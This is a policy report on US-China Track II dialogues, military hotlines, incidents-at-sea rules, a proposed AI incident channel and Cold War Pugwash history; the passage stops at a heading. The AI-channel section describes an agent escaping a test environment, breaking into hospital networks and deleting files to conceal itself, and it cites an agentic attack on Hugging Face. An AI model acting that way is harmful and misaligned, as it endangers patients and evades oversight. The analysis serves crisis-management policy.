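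The official talks in Geneva are a reason to doubt the influence of unofficial dialogue, since years of it had not ensured that the two governments came to discuss the same things. *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (CISS, 2024) records that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had held nine rounds by February 2024. Three months later, American and Chinese officials arrived in Geneva with different expectations about the agenda. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings and has taken part in the dialogue since it began, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared.

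The dialogue has been better at surviving political change. It began in Trump's first term, continued under Biden, and held at least three rounds during the 28 months between the official sessions on AI. Xiao says that tension between the governments has limited its progress and that new American sanctions make meetings harder. In Hass's experience, several meetings may achieve nothing before one suddenly makes progress. If he is right, a donor could easily misjudge the dialogue from a single session.

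The dialogue is still active. According to CISS (2026), more than 40 people attended the 14th round in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, where they discussed loss of control, misuse of AI by non-state groups, and AI's effects on nuclear and biological security. In June the Chinese team published Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). In it, Sun suggests extending the Lima principle to other powerful weapons but thinks experts should first discuss which weapons to include. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

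### Other dialogues

INHR, a non-governmental organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) have run a dialogue that included a session on AI and biological risks. Experts may find this subject easier to discuss than weapons the two militaries might use against each other, because a terrorist with a pathogen would threaten both countries. Much more is publicly known about the dialogue's purpose than about its results.

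Pacific Forum runs its nuclear talks with the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS). Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* says its grant enabled the two sides to meet in person for the first time in five years, and calls these the only unofficial US-China talks focused on strategic nuclear issues. There may now be others. CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that supports US-China exchanges, describes a third round of talks in Beijing on nuclear deterrence and AI, organised by China's Grandview Institute and the British mediation group Inter Mediate.

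The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has received money for several dialogues. Carnegie China organised one between American and Chinese experts, and other talks also included Russians. In December 2024 Founders Pledge began working with Carnegie on a project about the catastrophic risks of AI competition. The project was to include unofficial US-China talks and work with AI companies.

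The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists and mainly produce public statements, such as one on the dangers of advanced AI from a meeting in Beijing. FAR.AI, a research organisation, is the umbrella organisation for the series. Representatives of some Chinese companies signed the Beijing statement, according to *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024). A joint statement can reassure people in each country that the other's scientists share their worries, and it makes a warning harder to dismiss as a trick to slow a rival down. But the scientists cannot promise that their governments or employers will do what they recommend.

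The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, host the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks. It brings together the American organisers of dialogues, their funders and US officials. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* explains that organisers often do not know what others are doing. Leading Chinese AI experts receive invitations to several dialogues on similar topics, while other subjects get no attention. Founders Pledge describes plans for the group to meet twice a year and compare what each dialogue had learned, without naming the speakers, but does not describe the results of any meeting.

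Several less specialised dialogues also discuss AI. The National Committee on US-China Relations, the private New York group that Bessent addressed, runs one on the digital economy. Its October 2025 round ended with joint recommendations to both governments (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026). The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) held another in August 2024, with former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie and former US treasury secretary Larry Summers leading the American side (CPIFA, *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully*, 2024).

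Unofficial talks on AI continued in 2026. Sacks joined several in Shanghai and Beijing that summer and called them "very substantive". In September the National Committee expected to meet again within months. It is less clear whether some dialogues that Founders Pledge has supported were still active. Founders Pledge extended its funding of Pacific Forum's talks into 2025 but does not report whether they continued after that. Its accounts also do not show whether the INHR, Carnegie and AI safety dialogues met in 2026.

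### Costs and funders

According to Founders Pledge, a session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, including the venue and the briefings before and after. The table lists grants from Founders Pledge's fund for global catastrophic risks and from donors that Founders Pledge advises.

| Recipient | Purpose | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | US-China dialogue on AI | $100,000 |
| INHR and CACDA | US-China session on AI and biological risks | €115,000 |
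| Pacific Forum and CFISS | US-China dialogues on nuclear risks | $200,000 |
| Carnegie China | US-China dialogue | $100,000 |
| Carnegie Endowment | Project on AI competition, including dialogues | $300,000 |
| National Academies | Conclave for organisers, officials and funders | $429,000 |
| Carnegie Endowment | US-China-Russia dialogues | part of $2.4 million |
| RAND, a research institute | US-China-Russia dialogues on risks in space | part of $3 million |

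At the usual price, the 14 rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue would have cost between $1.4 million and $4.2 million. They may have cost less, because the experts met online during the pandemic. Most of the money must have come from other donors. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest founded.

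Founders Pledge argues that these dialogues are good value compared with research projects, articles and policy meetings that try to reach the same officials less directly. That depends on whether officials listen. A $200,000 session would be worth far more than it cost if it changed how a government handles a crisis, but almost nothing if it repeated an earlier meeting with the same guests.

### Risks and safeguards

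#### Spying and leaks

One of Ruhl's interviewees said that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Organisers often accept this because a spy can carry a reassuring message home, but the spy may also learn something the Americans did not mean to reveal.

Guest and Williams identify two ways that participants in talks on advanced AI could reveal dangerous information. They might explain how to build a more capable system, or they might disclose what their country's systems can already do. They could disclose these capabilities deliberately, to build trust, or accidentally, while discussing the research that companies are funding. If a rival learned that the AI running a power grid was easy to fool, for instance, it would know where to attack.

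Guest and Williams recommend safer topics, such as how companies assess a model before release, what has worked in national regulation, and how to detect when an AI system is behaving abnormally. Experts can discuss much of this without describing how to build a stronger model. However, a cautious organiser would leave out any safety method that also makes models more capable. Keeping to safe topics also would not stop an intelligence agency from copying a participant's laptop or recruiting the participant, and Guest and Williams do not analyse such espionage.

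It is less clear whether revealing a country's progress in AI would speed up a race. In one mathematical model, more disclosure increased the danger. In a later one, it did so only when a small lead greatly improved the chance of winning. Both models rely on strong assumptions, including that each AI developer behaves as a single, rational actor.

#### Disinformation and influence

A Chinese or American delegate could exaggerate their country's military AI to frighten the other side, or play it down to make the other side relax. Organisers can ask for evidence, question participants after the meeting about what they believed and why, and warn officials when nobody has confirmed a claim.

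Officials can also compare what people said in different dialogues, but matching reports may come from a single source. If the same Chinese expert makes the same claim at five dialogues, an official may receive five reports that appear to confirm one another. A government could also give several experts the same false story. The conclave could help officials notice the repetition, but they would still need independent evidence to judge whether the claim was true.

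A government may also use dialogues to shape opinion abroad. The Soviet and East German intelligence services funded Western peace movements and placed agents in them during the Cold War. Organisers can check where their money comes from and refuse some donors. The Chinese side has similar worries about Western donors, so Ruhl would ideally use funders from neutral countries, or a group of funders. That may reduce suspicion, but no choice of donor can completely hide that a dialogue is meant to influence both governments.

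#### Who speaks for China

According to Founders Pledge, Chinese experts attend these dialogues only with the Communist Party's permission. Sometimes the party hosts them. In August 2026, its International Department and the US-based Asia Society held a semi-official dialogue in Beijing that covered AI among other topics (Global Times, *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, 2026). About 40 people took part, including Chinese officials.

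This makes it harder to know whether a Chinese participant is giving a personal opinion. Five Chinese scholars who all describe AGI as distant may be following an instruction, or they may agree. But there are signs of real disagreement. In the 2025 Brookings discussion, Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, while Xiao said that other Chinese scientists strongly believed it was coming and that the debate was fierce.

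Close links to the state can also help Chinese participants pass on what they hear to the government. An independent scholar might speak more honestly but have no one in government to tell. A dialogue that aims to learn what Chinese scientists think therefore needs different participants from one that aims to reach the leadership, and organisers may struggle to achieve both at once.

#### Confusion with official policy

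A retired American general may sound as if he is speaking for the Pentagon, especially to people from a country where unofficial experts need official permission. If he suggests that the US government could accept a limit on drones, Chinese officials may expect an offer that never comes. American diplomats would then have to disown the idea, which could set back the official talks.

Organisers can reduce this risk by stating that participants do not represent their governments and by telling officials what they plan to discuss. American participants also have a legal reason to be careful, because the Logan Act of 1799 forbids some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments. Even so, a disclaimer may not convince Chinese listeners who know that American officials sometimes float proposals through these meetings, as Beran says they have.

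Keeping officials informed also depends on their interest. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages less with the dialogues than earlier administrations did. Scott Kennedy, who runs similar talks at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that such talks need some support from both governments to work. He said they can gain time and help prepare for official talks, but cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

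## Hotlines and agreements on handling incidents

The Chinese warning in 2020 may have come through unofficial talks, but American officers answered it over an official telephone link. To work in a crisis, such a link needs equipment that works at any hour, interpreters on call, and a way to rule out a faked voice or text. It also needs someone at the other end with the authority to answer, because a duty officer who can only promise to pass on a message is of little use when two warships are minutes apart.

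The two governments also have to agree roughly on what is worth reporting. If one says nothing about an event because it considers it trivial, but the other considers it an attack, the other will take the silence as concealment. The government receiving a message also needs a reason to believe it, especially if the message claims that an attack was an accident.

### The calls between Washington and Beijing

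The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998. The Defense Telephone Link has connected the Pentagon with China's defence ministry since 2008. But Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia policy, said in 2021 that the couple of times Americans had used the hotlines, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room.

In 1998 the two militaries also signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which committed their officers to meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air but set no rules for encounters. On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held them for 11 days.

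American diplomats struggled for hours to find a Chinese official who would discuss the collision. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, said afterwards that it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone when very difficult issues arose. China released the crew after the United States wrote that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. The letter did not accept blame for the collision. The maritime consultations had done little to speed up the diplomacy that ended the crisis.

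In August 2022, China responded to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by cancelling a planned call between regional commanders, as well as the annual policy talks and maritime consultations where officers get to know each other. Its list of cancellations did not include the Defense Telephone Link, so the line stayed in place.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused and later said that the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. By then the balloon was in the sea and no forces were facing each other, so Beijing took little risk by refusing. The episode therefore doesn't show that China would ignore a call while shots were being fired.

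The contacts resumed gradually after the Woodside summit. The two countries' top officers spoke by video in December 2023, and the maritime consultations restarted in Hawaii in April 2024. In September 2024 the American commander in the Pacific held a call with the head of China's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea. A link at this level may be more useful than one between ministers, because these commanders direct the ships and aircraft most likely to collide.

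The US and Chinese militaries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that cites Chinese state television.

### Why Beijing may leave a call unanswered

Some hotline calls probably go unanswered because of how China makes decisions. Its armed forces answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. An officer who improvises during a crisis may contradict the position the leadership later takes, so it is safest for him to wait, and better hotline equipment would not change that.

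China may also refuse a call on purpose. Refusing is an easy way to show anger, and it pressures a government that wants to talk. It can also deter American forces, because commanders who doubt that they could contain an accident near the Chinese coast may keep farther away.

Chinese officials also object to the patrols themselves. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Defence Minister Li Shangfu said the best way to avoid accidents was for countries to keep their warships and military aircraft away from other countries' territory. From this point of view, safety mechanisms help the United States continue a dangerous activity by making it less risky.

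Economists call this problem moral hazard, and it is possible in principle. But if a channel halved the chance that an encounter turned into a crisis, encounters would have to more than double before the total risk went up. American patrols also continued while the talks were suspended, so the lack of talks was not enough to keep American ships away. On the weekend of Li's speech, for example, a Chinese warship cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait.

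Refusing to answer calls is also dangerous for China. In 2020, Chinese officers feared an American attack, and the American military could reassure them. If the United States comes to expect no answer, it may not call when China most needs information.

### The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in the 1960s. Their ships and aircraft followed each other closely, pointed weapons at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker scraped against Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement, which their governments signed in Moscow in May 1972.

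The agreement did not limit the size of either navy or where it could sail. It told captains how to behave:

- Follow the international rules for preventing collisions, and keep well clear of the other side's ships.
- Do not manoeuvre through a formation of the other side's ships or hinder a carrier that is launching aircraft.
- Do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship.
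- Do not fly mock attacks against ships or drop objects near them.
- Use agreed signals to announce manoeuvres, and give several days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The Soviet side wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans preferred to let captains judge the distance. The agreement does not apply to submerged submarines.

After a collision, each navy had to send information to the other through its naval attaché, an officer stationed at the embassy. Delegations also met every year to review recent incidents, often with photographs and ships' records. The meetings were private, so officers could admit a mistake without embarrassing their government. As professional sailors, they would be affected by the results, so both sides had reason to keep the discussion practical.

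Incidents appear to have fallen by more than half. Sean Lynn-Jones's *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) reports American naval figures of over 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983. The comparison is rough because it relies on one navy's counts and on officers' views of what was dangerous. Better political relations probably explain part of the fall in the early 1970s, but not why the number was still low in 1983, when relations were among the worst of the Cold War.

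The agreement worked less well when the dispute was about whether a ship should be there at all, because rules about signals could not settle that. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The United States claimed a right to pass through those waters without asking permission, and the Soviet Union denied it.

In 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum with many rules for ships similar to those in the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. They added rules for aircraft the next year, but neither text is legally binding. The American and Soviet navies watched each other around the world, and both wanted protection from reckless captains on the other side. Most encounters between American and Chinese forces have happened near China, so Beijing has had less to gain from making them routine. This may change as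 China's navy operates farther from home.

### Rules for uncrewed vessels

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report. It would adapt the approach of the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement to autonomous military systems, especially at sea and in the air. Its main purpose would be to make these systems' behaviour more predictable and to reduce doubt about whether a person intended what a machine did. Like the 1972 agreement, it would regulate observable behaviour.

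The table adapts five of the 1972 provisions to an uncrewed vessel. The wording is illustrative, and neither government has proposed it.

| 1972 provision | Version for an uncrewed vessel | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep clear and follow the collision rules | The software must obey the same rules near warships. | A hostile captain could learn how the vessel dodges and drive it away. |
| Signal manoeuvres | Lights or a radio code show that nobody is aboard and announce turns. | The marking also shows that an attack would kill nobody. |
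| Do not simulate attacks | Weapons point away, and targeting radar stays off. | A camera can track a target without any outward sign. |
| Send information after a collision | The owner reports any malfunction within hours and keeps the vessel's records. | The records could expose a weakness, or the owner could alter them. |
| Review incidents every year | Engineers join the naval officers. | Each navy may hide its worst failures. |

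Suppose an American uncrewed patrol vessel hits a Chinese frigate at night in the South China Sea and injures two sailors. Each side has reason to suspect the other. The frigate's captain calls by radio, but nobody is aboard the patrol vessel to reply. The American operator has lost the signal and doesn't know whether the vessel hit something or the Chinese captured it.

Under such an agreement, the frigate's captain would know from the lights that the vessel was uncrewed and would have a number to call. The operator could tell him that the steering had failed and that nobody had ordered the turn. The captain might not believe this, but he could check part of it against his ship's radar recording, which would show whether the vessel had wandered before the collision or headed straight for the frigate. Officers could examine the rest at the next review.

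The agreement would also have to settle who may pick up the damaged vessel. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines while the American ship operating it was nearby. The American crew radioed to ask for it back, but the Chinese ship sailed away with it. China returned the drone five days later and said it had wanted to identify an unknown object that might endanger shipping. A sensible rule might let a warship tow a drifting vessel out of a shipping lane but require it to return the vessel promptly and unopened, though a navy would be tempted to look inside an advanced drone first.

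### The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a channel for handling AI incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer network. Unlike a collision between ships, such a break-in leaves no visible damage, and the government whose company built the agent may not know what happened. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the proposal. Both governments announced their agreement within a week, which may explain why they gave so few details.

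| Question | Public position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will there be a channel? | Both governments have agreed to set one up. |
| What is it for? | Bessent describes direct alerts about serious incidents. |
| Which incidents are serious? | Neither government has defined them. |
| Who sends and receives alerts? | Neither government has named an office. |
| How soon must an alert follow? | Neither government has announced a deadline. |
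| What happens after an alert? | Neither government has explained this. |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. This would work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it is less clear how it would work for the many Chinese models that anyone can download. If a criminal in a third country used one to attack an American bank, the Chinese government might learn of the attack from the news, and it could reasonably deny that it was responsible for reporting it.

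#### Who might run it

Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the AI dialogue, are senior enough to make decisions, but they cannot monitor alerts around the clock. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies.

Neither country has an obvious office to receive alerts about AI incidents. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main American agency for testing AI, part of the Commerce Department, has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no equivalent central body and splits oversight among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others. An alert could reach one of these offices and wait while officials worked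 out which was responsible.

Technical staff would understand an alert but could not stop a military response. The most practical arrangement may be for engineers to handle most messages, with a rule for when they must contact a senior official. Melanie Sisson told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command and control or similarly critical systems.

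The United States and Russia provide a model for this. In 2013 they agreed to also use their nuclear risk reduction centres for messages about dangerous cyber incidents, and added a telephone line between senior officials. The Obama administration used the centres in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny any interference, so the exchange did not settle who was responsible.

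#### What would trigger a message

Triolo thinks the likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects a focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Warnings under Chan's threshold might come only after the harm had occurred. Triolo's would bring earlier warnings, but perhaps so many that officials stopped reading them carefully.

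*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, gives a longer list. It includes autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed safeguards against biological weapons, a significant loss of control, and theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The list is meant for company reporting rules, and not every item would suit a channel between rivals. An American official who discovered the theft of a leading model's weights would be unlikely to tell Beijing, which might be the main suspect.

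GCSP also suggests a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, similar to the one in a New York law. That is far too slow for a crisis, though it may be quick for a regulator. The deadline also has no effect until the company discovers the problem. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI found out only on 20 July that they were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

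A government may not learn of an AI incident even after the company involved knows about it. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, as Lee and Hedlin explain, and bills to require this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September does not require reports to regulators either. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is developing ways to report AI-related breaches, but it cannot compel companies to use them. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but the reports go to a state office.

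China has more power over its companies and has recently required safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. That does not guarantee faster reporting, because a manager who fears punishment may hide an incident until he has fixed it, and local officials may do the same.

### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on hacking exercises. Because of a setup error, the agent reaches the real internet, breaks into the network of a hospital group in Shanghai and deletes files to hide the break-in. The hospitals lose access to drug records and start turning ambulances away.

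Six hours later, Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States. They cannot tell from this whether the cause is an accident, a criminal or an American intelligence operation. The company has not noticed anything. If Chinese officials use the channel to ask what is happening, American officials can truthfully answer only that nobody in Washington knows, and the Chinese side may think they are lying.

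An American warning would be much more convincing if it arrived before China asked about the attack. Suppose Chinese officials think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. A government whose company had caused the attack by accident might have a 40% chance of sending a warning before the victim traced it, while one that had ordered the attack might have only a 5% chance. An early warning would then raise the probability of an accident from 50% to about 89%. Once accused, nearly any government would say the attack was an accident. If an innocent government had a 95% chance of saying so and a guilty one had a 90% chance, the claim would raise the probability of an accident only to about 51%.

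A late message can still help if it includes something the Chinese side can check. The Americans could list the servers the agent used and announce that the company will disconnect them at 18:00. Chinese engineers could then see whether the traffic stopped on time. The message could also identify the deleted files and explain how to fix the vulnerability the agent used. This would help the hospitals recover, whatever Beijing believed about the cause.

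A detailed technical account of the break-in would also teach Chinese experts what the American model could do, and perhaps how to repeat the attack against someone else. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful when tension is high, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The two sides could agree in advance on a short list of facts that every alert must contain, so officials would not have to debate each detail while the hospital was offline.

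The case is harder if the agent enters a government ministry, because governments routinely spy on each other's ministries. An American intelligence agency might already be in the same network, and a request for the agent's full records could expose the agency's work. The agency might also want to keep whatever the agent had copied. Beijing would know this, so it would trust an American explanation less than in the hospital case.

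If Chinese officials suspected that the intrusion was preparation for war, they might alert the armed forces while the technical staff were still exchanging messages. The officers on the Defense Telephone Link would then need the same information as the technical staff. Neither government has said how the AI channel would connect to the military lines.

### Whether the channel is operating

By late November 2026 there was no public sign that the channel was ready or had been used. The Straits Times reported that on 10 November Bessent still referred to it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials should settle the details in the coming days. Bessent's announcement after the meeting concerned human involvement in military decisions, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human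 control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included even that.

The two governments may have made private arrangements, because they might not want hackers to know which office receives the alerts. They would have less reason to hide that the channel had opened.

The United States and China could test a basic hotline before agreeing on every definition. Each side could name a duty office, exchange a test message once a week at an unannounced hour, and record how long the other took to reply. They could then use the Hugging Face break-in as an exercise, with American officials drafting the alert they would have sent if the target had been Chinese. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a conflict. The exercise would give both sides one to work through.

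## What Cold War dialogue changed

The Cold War is the best test of whether expert dialogue changes what governments do, because it lasted for decades and historians know which treaties followed. Most of the evidence concerns the Pugwash Conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, first met in July 1957. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) traces the meeting to a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others, which urged scientists to confer about the dangers of nuclear weapons. Participants did not formally represent their governments.

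It is hard to tell how much Pugwash achieved, because its members worked informally, governments still keep many relevant documents secret, and much of the praise comes from insiders. ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, has published extracts from a Soviet memorandum of September 1972 that traces the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and other agreements to Pugwash proposals. The memorandum comes from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant, who had good reason to present the conferences as a success.

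Some critics instead saw the Western scientists as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. They had reason to be suspicious, since Moscow controlled which Soviet scientists could attend and hoped to use the meetings for propaganda. In Czechoslovakia, Communist Party control ruled out independent participation, according to H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians.

### Sealed boxes and the 1963 test ban

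A government that agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons would want to know if its rival cheated. Tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive debris that other countries can detect, but an underground test can look like an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to study how to detect tests, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. They had very little data because only one underground test had taken place. The talks gave the two sides a new subject of dispute. By 1959 their official experts were openly challenging each other's data, theories and instruments, according to Physics Today.

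The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders suspected the inspectors would spy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year. American negotiators had wanted 10 to 12 and came down to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

American and Soviet scientists had developed a possible solution at a Pugwash meeting in 1962, according to British Pugwash (2025). They proposed "black boxes", unmanned stations with sealed recording equipment in earthquake-prone areas. The stations would not require foreign inspectors in the host country, and the seals would make the data harder to falsify.

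The boxes could have made each inspection more likely to find a secret test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distant instruments recorded 100 tremors a year in the Soviet Union that might be explosions, and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7% chance. If the boxes identified 80 of the tremors as earthquakes, only 20 would remain, and three inspections would have a 15% chance. The three inspections the Soviets offered would therefore have been more likely to find the test with the boxes than the Americans' seven would have been without them.

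The Soviet government took up the idea of using black boxes, but the Federation of American Scientists reported in March 1963 that the US government was cautious and saw them only as a supplement to inspections and its own detection systems. The talks stalled again over whether to allow three inspections or seven. That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that could be monitored without black boxes. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground.

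Even so, Founders Pledge reports that Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. Both knew the negotiations from the inside, so their view deserves some weight. The idea of the boxes may have kept both governments talking by showing them an option between foreign inspectors and no monitoring. But it had little effect on the terms of the treaty, which avoided the problem the boxes were meant to solve.

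Other events also pushed the two governments towards a treaty. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* describes the treaty as hastily arranged after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which had frightened both leaders. The American editor Norman Cousins also visited Khrushchev as Kennedy's emissary in 1962 and 1963, and the historian Allen Pietrobon (2016) argues that he helped move the stalled process forward. Cousins's role supports the case for unofficial diplomacy because he was not an official, but he carried messages for a president and did not solve a technical problem.

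Public fear of radioactive fallout best explains the treaty's form. Ending above-ground tests became popular after a survey found radioactive strontium in the baby teeth of children in St. Louis. A 2025 Pugwash presentation describes the ban as an environmental treaty rather than an arms control treaty. The ban removed most of the fallout but did little to restrict new weapons, and the world averaged about one nuclear test a week for the next three decades. Pugwash may have contributed indirectly here too, because it was an early forum where scientists compared data on the health effects of fallout.

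### The argument against missile defence

The case for Pugwash's influence on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty rests largely on *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. He argues that American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists that defences against nuclear missiles were dangerous, and that the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Martin, 2022) tests each step of this argument.

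Although missile defences do not kill anyone, the Americans argued against them partly because of their effect on the arms race. If one country could shoot down 150 incoming warheads, its rival could restore the balance by building 150 more, probably for less than the defence had cost.

The other part concerned a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack can destroy 800 of the victim's. The remaining 200 are enough to deter an attack if neither side has defences. If each side has a defence that stops 150 warheads, a side that strikes first would face only 50 in return. If it waited and the other side struck first with everything it had, 850 would get through. Both governments would therefore have a stronger reason to strike first if they thought war was coming.

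Many Soviet scientists were new to this way of thinking, since their country's military still planned to strike first if it saw an American attack coming. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who met him both times attributed the change to informal meetings in between. Much of the persuasion took place outside the main conferences. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) emphasises a smaller US-Soviet study group, which participants first proposed at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975.

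The scientists' influence on Soviet leaders is harder to document, because historians have found very little direct evidence of scientists making the case to them. Soviet participants did have personal and institutional connections to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and other decision-makers. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a military official in the same delegation argued against them, and the dispute caught the leadership's attention. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. One Soviet participant was a KGB agent who may have reported directly to the leadership.

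The Soviet government eventually used the American argument in public and in private talks. This fits Evangelista's account, but Soviet negotiators might have repeated American ideas to make bargaining easier. They could also have learned those ideas from American officials.

Brezhnev had other reasons to sign. He wanted an arms control success to improve relations with the United States, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in the same month. His advisers may also have concluded that missile defence would not work, in which case he gave up almost nothing by signing. Martin thinks it about equally likely that they had concluded this or that some were still optimistic. She thinks the scientists' warnings were crucial only if some were still optimistic, which implies roughly a 50% chance that Pugwash changed the Soviet decision.

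Her verdicts on the separate claims show where the evidence is thin.

| What dialogue might do | Evidence from the missile defence case |
|---|---|
| Produce new policy ideas | None |
| Change what participants think | Strong |
| Change views that would not have changed otherwise | Weak |
| Carry ideas to governments | Weak |
| Let governments share information | None |
| Build relationships between participants | Strong |
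| Advance solutions that both sides can accept | Weak |

The two strong conclusions are about the people who took part in the dialogues. The evidence that the dialogues influenced governments is weak, and that influence matters most to anyone funding dialogues to prevent a war. Kubbig is more confident than Martin and writes that the Americans brought about a radical change in Moscow's position, but Martin's caution is more convincing given the lack of records from inside the Soviet leadership.

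The treaty's benefits were also smaller than its fame suggests. It limited each country to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Martin doubts that it did much directly to slow the arms race, because neither country was about to build a nationwide defence and the Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing quickly. She thinks it did more good by improving relations and making later negotiations easier.

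Martin chose this case because it was probably one of the biggest successes of unofficial diplomacy. A historian of arms control commenting on her study warned about the effects of selecting a case for its outcome. Martin replied that she wanted to learn how large a success could be. That is a reasonable aim, but her study cannot show how often dialogues succeed.

Pugwash contacts could also have unplanned results. Henry Kissinger attended several meetings in the 1960s. In Prague in 1967, Antonín Šnejdárek, who had links to both Pugwash and Czech intelligence, told him that Moscow feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Kissinger became national security adviser two years later and went on to pursue such a rapprochement. Christian Ruhl, who recounts this in the Founders Pledge report, thinks Kissinger might well have seen the opportunity anyway. If the conversation did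 matter, East-West dialogue helped Washington put pressure on Moscow.

### The biological weapons that Moscow kept building

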